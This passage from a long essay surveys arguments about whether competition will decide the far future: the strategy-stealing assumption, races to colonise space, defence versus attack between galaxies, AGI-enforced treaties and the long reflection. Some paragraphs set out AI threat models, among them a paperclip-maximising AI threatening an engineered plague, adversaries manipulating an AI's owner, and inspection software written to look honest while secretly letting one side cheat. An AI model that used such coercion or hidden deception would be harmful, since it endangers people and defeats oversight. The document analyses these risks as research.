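Copying is easiest when the strategy is to gather resources. An AI that serves people can make money just as an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account. Strategies that depend on numbers are harder to copy. If everyone prefers to work with people who share their values, a group with 99% of the population gains more than a group with 1%. A majority can copy a minority's strategy, but the reverse is often not true. Even if the assumption is true, it implies only that a small group of altruists can get a small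 share of the future.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it isn't really true but is close enough for people to act as if it were. One failure is that humans care about things besides the distant future. If the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, some of which a majority might recover by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

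### Races that agreement could end

Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* conflates two different ways for good values to lose. One is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race between two countries that would both prefer smaller arsenals. Competitors can escape this by making an agreement and keeping it, and Carlsmith is optimistic that agents with better technology will often manage to. In the other, the strategy-stealing assumption fails, and agents with good values lose because a rival can do something they can't or won't do. The rival is content with the outcome, so it has no reason to negotiate.

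In a simple economic model of a contest, two civilisations own a galaxy each and compete for a third. Each burns part of its own galaxy to launch probes, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total burned. If both want to use what they end up with, each does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy, and each finishes with 1.25 galaxies on average. If they had agreed to split the third galaxy and burn nothing, each would have had 1.5. The waste grows with the number of competitors. Ten civilisations competing for one galaxy would together burn the equivalent of 90% of it.

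Now suppose one of the two is a locust, which likes burning things and will burn its whole galaxy to compete for the third. It would refuse to split the third galaxy peacefully, because it does not value the fuel that a treaty would save. The other civilisation could copy the locust and get an even chance of winning, but after burning its own galaxy it would finish with half a galaxy on average, which is less than it started with. Its best reply is therefore to burn nothing and let the locust take the third galaxy.

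This result depends on what the locust wants. A self-promoting entity that wanted as many lasting copies of itself as possible would probably sign the treaty, since copies need resources too. Carlsmith concedes that his choice of locusts is "a little cheat-sy". He could have picked a rival with any possible values, and he picked one that wants the waste that others would agree to avoid. Real competition might never produce such an agent. But he also suspects that agents gain an advantage as they come to value power and growth for their own sake, in which case selection would favour the more locust-like agents at every stage.

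### What an altruist may be unable to copy

Most of the other failures on Carlsmith's list could occur with rivals far less extreme than locusts. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy one that does all three. Honesty isn't always a handicap, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed, and some bad agents may have scruples of their own. But where cheating gives an advantage, Christiano thinks that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably violate the assumption, unless a majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. Carlsmith observes that the assumption comes from a tradition that judges acts mainly by their results, and its followers have fewer scruples to give up.

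Agents with other aims may still dislike what they have to do to win. The most competitive economy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post about which values are likely to spread through space, gives the example of a technology that engineers can develop only by running software that suffers. Civilisations that refused to run it would fall behind those that didn't care. If there were many ways to develop the technology, they could use another one. Otherwise, someone who refused on principle would lose their share of the universe. An altruist who weighs harms against benefits might run the software anyway, expecting to do far more good later. She would keep her share, but the suffering would count against whatever she achieved with it.

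Humans also have weaknesses that machines lack. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and an AI that serves people could not make the same threat in return. Christiano points out that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be just as vulnerable. He is more troubled by the subtler risk that, if an AI is instructed to do whatever its owner wants, an enemy can change the owner's mind instead of defeating the AI. Owners could protect themselves by talking to other people only under strict controls, but many would find that too great a sacrifice.

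Some values are easier to spread than others. For instance, it might be easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue a subtler goal. Supporters of the simple goal could then gain power by recruiting, and supporters of subtler values could not copy their message without winning converts to the wrong cause. Christiano doesn't object to every change in values that comes from persuasion, because people are sometimes right to change their minds when they hear a new argument. He would object if somebody searched through millions of possible arguments to find one that persuaded people.

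Simple values may also make alliances easier. Several AIs whose goals are easy to write down could merge them into an explicit compromise and act as a single agent, sooner than 99 groups of humans could reach an agreement. Christiano thinks humans could do almost as well by agreeing to divide whatever they gained together, or by holding a lottery for control of it.

Preventing value drift also takes resources, which agents that don't mind what their successors value can save. Christiano worries about drift between human generations perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds. His own values exist because many earlier generations gave way to later ones, so he is inclined to give way to his successors too. An altruist who agreed with him could devote fewer resources to preventing drift, but only if she trusted her successors to be altruists of some sort.

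Recklessness can be an advantage too. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't copy the threat, because they have too much to lose by carrying it out. Christiano has no firm opinion on how serious this is. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a group with few resources could trigger it, others would have to police every place that anyone had settled.

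A large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying its behavior, but this becomes much harder once the minority is on its way to another galaxy.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Small advantages would have the most time to add up in the settlement of space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights at such distances. The colonists start with varied values, and each colony's values resemble those of the colony that founded it.

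If colonies at the very front of the wave could keep up with it and still increase in number, some of them could give up that increase for a little more speed. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until colonies at the front have nothing left to trade for speed. By then, on average, only one of the seeds that an oasis launches survives to found another colony, and colonists who kept anything back for other purposes have fallen behind the front.

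The model implies that these colonists would spend huge amounts on small improvements. Suppose an oasis has to launch a trillion seeds for one to survive the journey. If tougher seeds halved the risk of failure per light-year, a million would be enough, so the colonists would be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each one.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would chase the front instead of building stable civilisations, if they kept their ancestors' preferences. He acknowledges that he has not modelled cooperation among colonies and has given little attention to slower waves of settlers with other aims.

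A decade later, Hanson (2008) reached a less bleak conclusion in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He argues that a lineage can occasionally leave a few settlers behind and still stay competitive for a long time, since competition selects only weakly against doing so. The settlers could fill the empty region after the front had passed, and he assumes that later arrivals would need too many resources to drive them out. What most of space is eventually like could therefore depend on rather arbitrary choices by the leading colonists, who might leave behind people who valued art, happiness, or almost anything else. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

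### A trillionth of the speed

Carl Shulman gave the best-known reply to the wildfire argument in 2012. He imagined a race between "locusts", which only expand, and "Eudaimonians", who want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians could expand at almost the maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and create those lives afterward. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument and says it is open to serious challenge.

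The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions for creating good lives. But any probe that can build a copy of itself in a strange galaxy already needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology, which might take up many exabytes. Shulman supposes that the extra instructions would increase this by a billionth, or one gigabyte per exabyte. The probe's fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than its data, so he guesses that the instructions would slow it by perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the locusts and arrive about four days after them.

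To see how much this guess matters, suppose that two civilisations start d light-years apart at the same moment, space does not expand, and neither blocks the other's way. The slower one travels at a fraction k of the faster one's speed and gets every place that it can reach first. These places form a ball with a radius of

kd/(1 − k²)

If the civilisations start 10 light-years apart and the slower one has a 1% penalty, k is 0.99 and the slower one gets a ball with a radius of about 500 light-years. That ball is about a hundredth as wide as the Milky Way, and the faster civilisation gets the rest of the universe.

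With a penalty of a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light-years. No one could travel nearly that far, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years. Within that distance the edge of the ball is almost flat, and each civilisation gets half of what it can reach. A penalty this small would matter only if civilisations could travel vastly farther.

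The table gives the slower or later civilisation's share for several handicaps. In the model used, the reachable universe is a static sphere 15 billion light-years in radius, and both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light.

| Handicap, starting 10 light-years from the rival | Share of the reachable universe |
| --- | --- |
| One trillionth slower | 50% |
| One ten-billionth slower | 44% |
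| One billionth slower | 4% |
| 1% slower | Practically nothing |
| Same speed, launches 1 year later | 45% |
| Same speed, launches 5 years later | 25% |
| Same speed, launches 10 years later | Nothing |

Shulman's estimate could be a hundred times too low without changing his conclusion much. If it were ten thousand times too low, the Eudaimonians would get almost nothing. They would be more secure if they started further from their rivals. If the two civilisations began in galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance to Andromeda, the slower one would still get 48% with a penalty of one in 100,000.

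Shulman adds that accidents, such as meteorite impacts, would matter far more than his tiny penalty. That is true for any single probe, but accidents would not offset a larger, steady penalty on one civilisation, because both sides would send out enormous numbers of probes and chance would affect both about equally.

The weight of the instructions is probably the Eudaimonians' smallest problem. Extra weight slows a probe even less near the speed of light. At 96% of that speed, 1% more weight with the same launch energy lowers the speed by only 0.06%. Delays on the way are much more dangerous. If all probes stop to refuel every million light-years, and the Eudaimonians spend an extra hour at each stop checking that the new probes have the right values, their share falls to 44%. If the check takes an extra day, it falls to 0.2%. To avoid this, they would have to do the checking in flight or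 send probes to distant galaxies with few stops.

The table also shows why haste, one of the items on Carlsmith's list, is so worrying. A civilisation that spent ten years thinking before it launched would lose everything to an equally fast neighbour 10 light-years away that didn't stop to think. Shulman's proposal would let it launch immediately and think later, because its probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after them. This is what Christiano means by flexible influence. The proposal doesn't help people who are unsure whether anyone should settle space at all, or who want safeguards in place before the first probe leaves.

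A group that takes time to prepare can still arrive first. Sandberg describes a group that heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can manage only 55%, which would take about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. Over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases speed by as little as one part in a billion. An altruist need not lose by waiting to launch if she uses the time to become faster, although a sensible rival would do the same.

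### Mutation, defence and waste

Even if the Eudaimonians' probes were fast enough, their instructions might be corrupted on the journey. A chance error could produce a probe that pursued only expansion, and its descendants might outrun the others. Shulman replied that error correction makes harmful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things. Finnveden's earlier calculations support Shulman's point for random errors.

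They don't cover mistakes in redesigning a probe. But both of Hanson's models assume that technology has stopped improving, so the settlers would have little reason to redesign anything. Selection also has fewer generations to act on when probes travel farther between stops. Probes that stop every 10 light-years go through a billion generations in 10 billion light-years, while probes that stop every million light-years go through only 10,000. Sandberg expects long hops and few generations, and gives this as a reason colonists might not behave as Hanson predicted.

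One critic doubted that anyone would bother to send such instructions, since creating happy people in a distant galaxy brings no profit to those who pay for the probes. Shulman answered that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that filling the universe with locusts isn't an exciting cause. Probes that would eventually create something people value might attract more support.

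The critic also objected that if defending territory took a lot of resources, settlers might have to put everything they had into weapons. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help, but accepted that the need for defence could interfere with very long-term plans. The Eudaimonians could respond by using their resources quickly, before anyone came to take them. But Sandberg cites an argument that resources will be far more useful in the distant future, so using them too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰.

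The remaining objection is that the Eudaimonians might have to burn nearly everything to keep up. Locusts left behind the front might dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, if the information they sent ahead would make the leading probes a trillionth faster for a while. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would also do some of this at first, whenever it increased the resources they could eventually turn into good lives. But as the universe filled up, there would be less left to win. They could stop burning resources well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

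The contest over the third galaxy illustrates his point. If that galaxy is the last one within reach, the altruist's best reply to a locust is to burn nothing. If it is also a base for reaching others, and therefore worth four galaxies to her, her best reply is to burn her entire galaxy, as the locust does. An altruist who looked far enough ahead would therefore behave like a locust early on. She might still have plenty to use later, because the outermost tenth of the reachable distance contains 27% of the reachable volume. Even if she burned everything before that, she could keep whatever part of the 27% she won.

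She may never need to burn so much, because dust collisions, radiation damage and the need to slow down at the destination limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Sandberg calculates that the fuel for a very fast expansion is a tiny fraction of the resources the colonists could reach. If engineers could convert matter completely into energy, one solar system could send some 54 million kilograms of probes at 96% of the speed of light to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (Sandberg gives a figure ten times smaller, but his formula yields this one.) Carlsmith's locust, which burns a galaxy to travel 1% faster, may therefore be wasting its fuel.

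Civilisations could still waste resources racing each other under a speed limit. Once all probes travel equally fast, which one arrives first depends partly on luck, and a civilisation can improve its odds by launching more of them. The contest model then applies again, and two civilisations use up half the prize's value competing for it unless they agree not to. Sandberg warns that settlers lose the ability to enforce agreements as they spread out, so they would have to agree on the rules before they lost contact.

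## Would today's rivalries persist?

Today's states, companies and ideologies would still be rivals in the far future only if each survived, none got far enough ahead to absorb the rest, and they never settled their differences for good. Rivalry itself requires much less, because it needs only two or more competitors at any time, and new ones can replace old ones.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of someone in AD 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have thought of the Byzantine and Persian empires. Within about fifty years, the followers of a religion that did not exist in 600 had destroyed the Persian empire and taken Egypt and Syria from the Byzantines. This ended the old rivalry, but there were still rival powers in the region.

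The records of companies and empires also suggest that a particular pair of rivals seldom lasts. If half of all companies disappear every ten years, two given companies have about a one in a million chance of both lasting a century. If empires have Ciliberti's average lifetime of 298 years and a constant risk of collapse, two given empires have about a one in 800 chance of both lasting another thousand years. But ideologies can outlive the states that hold them.

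The most prominent rivalry today is between the United States and China. *The Future of the International System*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes China as challenging the American-led order while the United States retreats from it and countries cooperate less through international bodies. AI companies in both countries are also competing to build more capable systems. This is weak evidence about rivalries in later centuries, because the changes CSIS describes span about thirty years, a tenth of an average empire's lifetime, and many of the leading AI companies are less than thirty years old.

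### Changes nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future is not necessarily bad, and a future people chose could still include competition. For example, a government might decide that businesses should keep competing for customers.

Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose.

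People today may underrate this kind of change. Many countries can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage because they are far richer than survival requires. Technology also changes so fast that selection seldom has time to spread the practices best suited to one stage before the next begins. If growth and invention slow down, both protections could disappear.

Assadi thinks competition would stop shaping events only if there were a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance, supposing the others have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get that probability below 1%, they would have to give each one a chance of about 78%. These estimates are lower bounds because a world government might not use its power in time, or might not last. Even one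 that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

### One rival wins

A world government could arise through conquest, and faster-than-exponential growth might enable a country that started only slightly ahead to conquer the others. If two economies both grow by 5% a year, a 10% lead is still 10% a century later. Growth is faster than exponential when the growth rate rises, as it might if AI systems did the research that improved AI. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that even a small lead could then soon become decisive.

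The simplest model of this makes the growth rate proportional to size:

dy/dt = ky²

Here y is the size of an economy, t is time in years and k is a constant. If k is 0.05, an economy of size 1 initially grows at 5% a year, and one of size 1.1 at 5.5%.

| Year | Follower's size | Leader's size | Leader's size relative to follower's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
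| 15 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

In this model both economies become infinite within twenty years, so actual growth would have to slow down. The follower reaches every size about 1.8 years after the leader, however large the gap between them looks. If growth stopped at some limit, the follower would catch up about 1.8 years after the leader reached it. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use that time to do something irreversible, such as disarming the follower.

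Settling space first might be enough. In the earlier model of a race through space, a civilisation could launch a year late and still get 45% of the reachable universe, because it started 10 light-years from its rival. Two countries on the same planet have no such distance between them, so if their probes travel equally fast, whichever country launches first reaches everything first.

Slower changes in growth could also let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from 15% to perhaps 95%. If he means the same gain relative to the rest of the world, the final share should be about 76%. Several countries might also speed up at nearly the same time or copy the leader's technology, and the model above doesn't allow for either.

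Economic dominance may not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on intercepting nuclear missiles but never built an impenetrable defense. If a country with a large technological lead built one, it might be able to conquer the world without having most of the world's wealth.

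The winner could still break up into new rivals, so a victory would end today's rivalries more surely than it would end rivalry.

### A balance freezes

Today's rivals have a better chance of surviving under defence dominance, when holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. A weak state can then keep what it has against a stronger one, even if it maintains practices that would otherwise make it lose. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the continents, because for thousands of years farmers had no ships that could reach them.

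Their protection ended when ships improved. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks defence dominance could become permanent if it still held at technological maturity, when there would be no new weapons to invent. He considers star systems the most plausible case.

If nobody can seize a star system, the first division of space matters a great deal. Systems would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began under a "finders keepers" rule, or to the richest at an auction. A country with 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its wealth might get a quarter of all star systems at auction, but only 4% if everyone received an equal share. Owners could later sell or give away their systems, but what they had to trade would still depend on the first division. Even a carefully designed procedure could be misguided, with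 equally lasting effects.

This division could come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. If it did come that soon, today's states and companies might still exist, and their relative power at that moment could become permanent.

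Fixed borders would not stop values from changing, because people and machines could go on competing inside each territory, and some groups would grow faster than others. Defence dominance prevents a group that takes over one territory from spreading by force to the next, so selection would act on many separate populations instead of one.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage in space

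Millidge has analysed a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation that can use the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent. The attacker can use lasers, very fast missiles or an invasion fleet. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, presents the analysis in some detail.

A laser gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than its light. If an attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts on the Earth, the planet would receive enough energy in about a millisecond to blow it apart. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his figures imply about a millisecond.) But lasers are hard to aim at distant targets that can move. From 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes course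 at random could be almost anywhere by then.

Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they arrive after the light from their launch. If they travel at 90% of the speed of light, a watchful defender would have up to 280,000 years of warning. The defender only has to push them far enough off course to miss. Invasion ships are even easier to stop because they have to slow down, which makes them visible for thousands of years.

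Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. It would spread its population across billions of small habitats on unpredictable paths, watch the surrounding space and hide weapons for retaliation. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by attacking another. Wiblin infers that a brief period of settlement will almost entirely decide who owns what. He puts that period at a few million years. That is reasonable for one galaxy and its neighbours, but settling the most distant reachable galaxies would take many billions of years.

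An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but finds errors in the physics. The most important error concerns how laser beams spread out. Over 2.5 million light-years, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a disc nearly 60 million kilometres across. Even so, if the attacker's beams still carried 10³⁵ watts in total, the Earth would catch enough of that power to be blown apart in about six hours.

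The critique also objects that deflecting a missile takes far more energy than a nudge, about 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a million tonnes. But accelerating that missile to 90% of the speed of light takes at least 10²⁶ joules, so the defender could miss hundreds of thousands of times and still use less energy than the attacker.

Its strongest objection is that Millidge assumes two equally advanced civilisations, and that this assumption largely determines the conclusion. A mature civilisation could easily destroy one still confined to one or a few planets, as humanity is. Defenders also lose much of their advantage at short range, where an attacker's information is only years or hours old. Millidge's argument therefore gives little reason to think that rivals who still share a solar system would be safe from each other.

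Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that at the limits of technology, destruction will beat any defence. For example, nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, though countries take centuries to build. He worries most about self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space. The danger increases with the number of independent groups able to cause such a disaster. If a million civilisations each had a one in a trillion chance per year of causing one, there would be a 63% chance of at least one disaster within a million years.

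A commenter who signs as Lukas disagrees. He puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%, mainly because targets can move unpredictably, and expects an advanced civilisation to find and destroy hostile replicators before they become too dangerous. He takes vacuum decay more seriously, but points out that physicists in a survey rated the chance that anyone could cause it much lower than the chance that it is possible in principle. He also suggests that settlers could take AI monitors with them to stop anyone from trying.

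Stone and Millidge are partly discussing different things. Vacuum decay would destroy territory, but nobody could use it to take any. If it is possible, defenders in space might have the advantage against attackers who want more resources, but no defence against anyone willing to destroy everything.

Fear of retaliation could keep the peace even without strong defences. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that no interstellar attack is certain to succeed, because the victims may have remote habitats or colony ships that escape and strike back. That risk would deter attackers who want to survive, but not Carlsmith's locusts if they cared only about expanding quickly.

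On Earth, attackers may currently have the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology and critical infrastructure, since many viruses have no cure and some systems go unpatched for decades. Today's rivals would have to survive this period before any defence dominance in space could protect them.

### Rivals bind themselves

Rivals might also agree to stop competing. The fishermen in Alexander's essay fail because they can't punish cheats, but real fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, solved a similar problem in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.

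States find this harder, partly because a country may use what it gains from an agreement to demand more later. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and both know that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, so both would do better by splitting the territory 60 to 40. But if the extra territory raised the stronger country's chance of winning a later war to 80%, that war would be worth only 10 to the weaker one. The stronger country could then demand nearly everything, so the weaker one does better to fight now.

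An AGI-enforced treaty would remove this problem by making the later demand impossible. The two countries would train an AGI to understand the treaty and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. Every military and police AI in both countries would also have to obey the treaty, so neither government could order its forces to break it. MacAskill thinks both sides would often want such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid losses from conflict.

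Each country would have to check what the other's AI systems were trying to do. MacAskill expects researchers will eventually be able to read an AI's goals from its neural network, at least in principle. Assadi is more doubtful about these "treaty bots", because future AI systems may understand their own networks no better than people understand their own brains.

He illustrates how hard it is to trust even ordinary software with a 2015 contest that invited programmers to write code for inspecting nuclear warheads that would look honest to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its actual weapons. A treaty would also have to cover undeclared systems, since one hidden factory might be enough to build an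 army that did not obey the treaty.

Inspections can also reveal too much. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, but the evidence could show an enemy how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a country prove such a claim without revealing anything else. Countries could also deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated, as some economists have proposed for climate treaties. A deposit works only if it is worth more than a country could gain by cheating, which would be hard to arrange if a cheater could gain most of space.

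### Whether competition could become permanent

Some people think the world is already locked into competition. On this view, any state that stops acquiring power risks being conquered by one that hasn't, and no powerful state will voluntarily submit to a world authority. States may change their religions, governments and moral views while still competing for power. This is sometimes called multilateral lock-in, because no single power has to choose or enforce it.

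Critics reply that rivalries usually dissolve. European countries fought each other for centuries, but most now cooperate as members of the European Union. An autocrat could prolong a regime through surveillance and a carefully controlled succession, but it is less clear what would make a particular rivalry last.

The European example shows that old enemies can stop fighting, but not that competition in general is ending. European Union members still compete with each other economically, and together they compete with the United States and China. Assadi describes a similar pattern over a much longer period, in which bands gave way to small farming societies, then to large civilisations, and then to a world dominated by one or a few superpowers. At each stage, some former rivals became parts of a larger competitor. Extending the trend would lead to a world government, but the last merger would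 differ from the others because there would be no outside rival to unite against.

Assadi suggests that competition could settle into a permanent pattern if technology stopped improving, much as Hanson describes competition ending with the fittest values. The industrial revolution transformed farming societies by changing which practices were advantageous, but there might never be another such revolution. The same kind of competitor could then keep winning, even if the particular competitors changed.

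This would not necessarily be terrible, because states that compete for migrants have a reason to be good places to live. Millidge's argument about cooperation might apply to these states too. But states will compete for migrants only while migrants are useful to them, and AGI could make migrants' labour unnecessary.

Ending competition on Earth would not solve the problem permanently either. As Finnveden pointed out to Assadi, the same problem will arise whenever civilisations from different planets meet. They could ignore each other only if defence was stronger than attack by then.

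## Can lock-in be avoided without leaving the outcome to competition?

To keep competition from deciding the future, somebody has to restrain everyone who might compete. A power able to do that could also impose its own values, but without one, the values that spread fastest may win. Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's name for this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The proposals below all lock something in, but they differ in how much and in whom people would have to trust to enforce it.

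### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from fitness-maximisers. He calls the first, preventing fitness-maximisers from arising, a "non-starter". Some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. Prevention might still help in particular cases, for example through a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

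The other way is to change which traits lead to growth. Bostrom points out that laws and social attitudes already help determine who prospers, so a society could deliberately arrange them to favour eudaemonic agents. It could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental work, but it would then lose the benefits of outsourcing. He thinks taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds would be more efficient. Fitness-maximisers that don't threaten the eudaemonic agents' resources could continue to exist, and many would be useful.

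Suppose fitness-maximisers and eudaemonic agents each hold half of all wealth. The fitness-maximisers reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The eudaemonic agents spend 2% of their wealth each year on things they value, so it grows by 3%. If the government takes 1% of the fitness-maximisers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 4% and their shares stay equal. However, the wealth of a rival society made up entirely of fitness-maximisers would still grow by 5%, and if the two societies started level, the rival would be 2.6 times as rich after a century. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy for long.

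His singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if nearly everyone held it and it included rules for its own enforcement. A singleton would have to keep its basic laws in force, but it could permit experiments, because it could step in later if one turned out badly.

People could also change their own minds more safely through what Bostrom calls safety pacts. Before altering itself, an upload would appoint a copy of itself as overseer, and the copy could undo the alteration if it judged that the change had made things worse. Settlers in space would have a built-in desire to obey the singleton's laws and to give their successors the same desire. As technology improved, the checks on successors would become stricter, so the chance of defection would approach zero. That chance would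 have to fall quickly for the laws to last, as with MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity".

A policy of this kind needs a test of which minds count as eudaemonic, and selection would favour the minds that passed it with the least effort. If any mind that spent an hour a day on art received the subsidy, the fastest-growing minds would soon be those that produced the least demanding art the inspectors accepted. The singleton could keep revising the test, but only if its officials still cared about the test's purpose.

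Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton would reduce some risks but increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. He therefore treats whether anyone should work towards one now as a separate question.

### The long reflection

MacAskill would prefer to postpone choosing values. In *What We Owe the Future*, he describes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, that suggests this period would last perhaps tens of thousands of years. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

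During this period, values would spread through argument rather than through conquest or population growth. MacAskill suggests protecting free speech, encouraging political experiments, and adopting international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

Waiting to settle space may lose very little of the future's value. Christiano guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of it, so even a million years would lose only about 0.1%. But this assumes that nobody else sets out in the meantime. In the earlier model of a race through space, a civilisation that launched ten years after an equally fast neighbour 10 light-years away got nothing.

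The enforcer would therefore have to stop every launch for the whole period. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a risk of collapse of no more than about 0.7% per century, some 40 times lower than the average empire's, and an institution that stable could lock in almost anything.

Hanson's main objection is to giving central organisations, or global mobs, the power to regulate competition. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they will converge much faster under such regulation. He thinks many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He grants that MacAskill is less sure than most that he knows the best values, but says MacAskill never considers the risk that his own remedies would create.

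Hanson is probably right about speed if selection is slow, because a small growth advantage can take thousands of years to spread, while a world authority could ban a religion within a decade. But if uploads copied themselves every month, competition might determine the outcome before regulators could act. His objection also assumes that regulators would use their power to promote particular values. Antitrust officials haven't taken over the economies they regulate, but courts and legislatures can overrule them, and no institution could overrule a world regulator.

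Hanson had already dismissed the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). One critic replied that Hanson cares less than most people about whether the future is good by present standards. That may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't answer his point about regulators, which should worry anyone whose values the regulators might not share.

### Whether reflection would produce agreement

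Hanson also doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. MacAskill has since become doubtful that it would lead people to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that today's moral agreement is mostly about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and that once everyone has plenty of these, people will disagree about what to do with them. A life designed to maximise pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. They expect small differences in views to grow with reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart as they walk.

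Their argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that some people learn them but aren't moved to act on them, while others avoid learning them in case they would be. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same view. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are the most pleasant.

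A long reflection could still reveal factual mistakes and rule out some terrible options. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, it would probably leave several groups that understood their disagreements better but still had to divide the universe among themselves.

### The neglect of institutions

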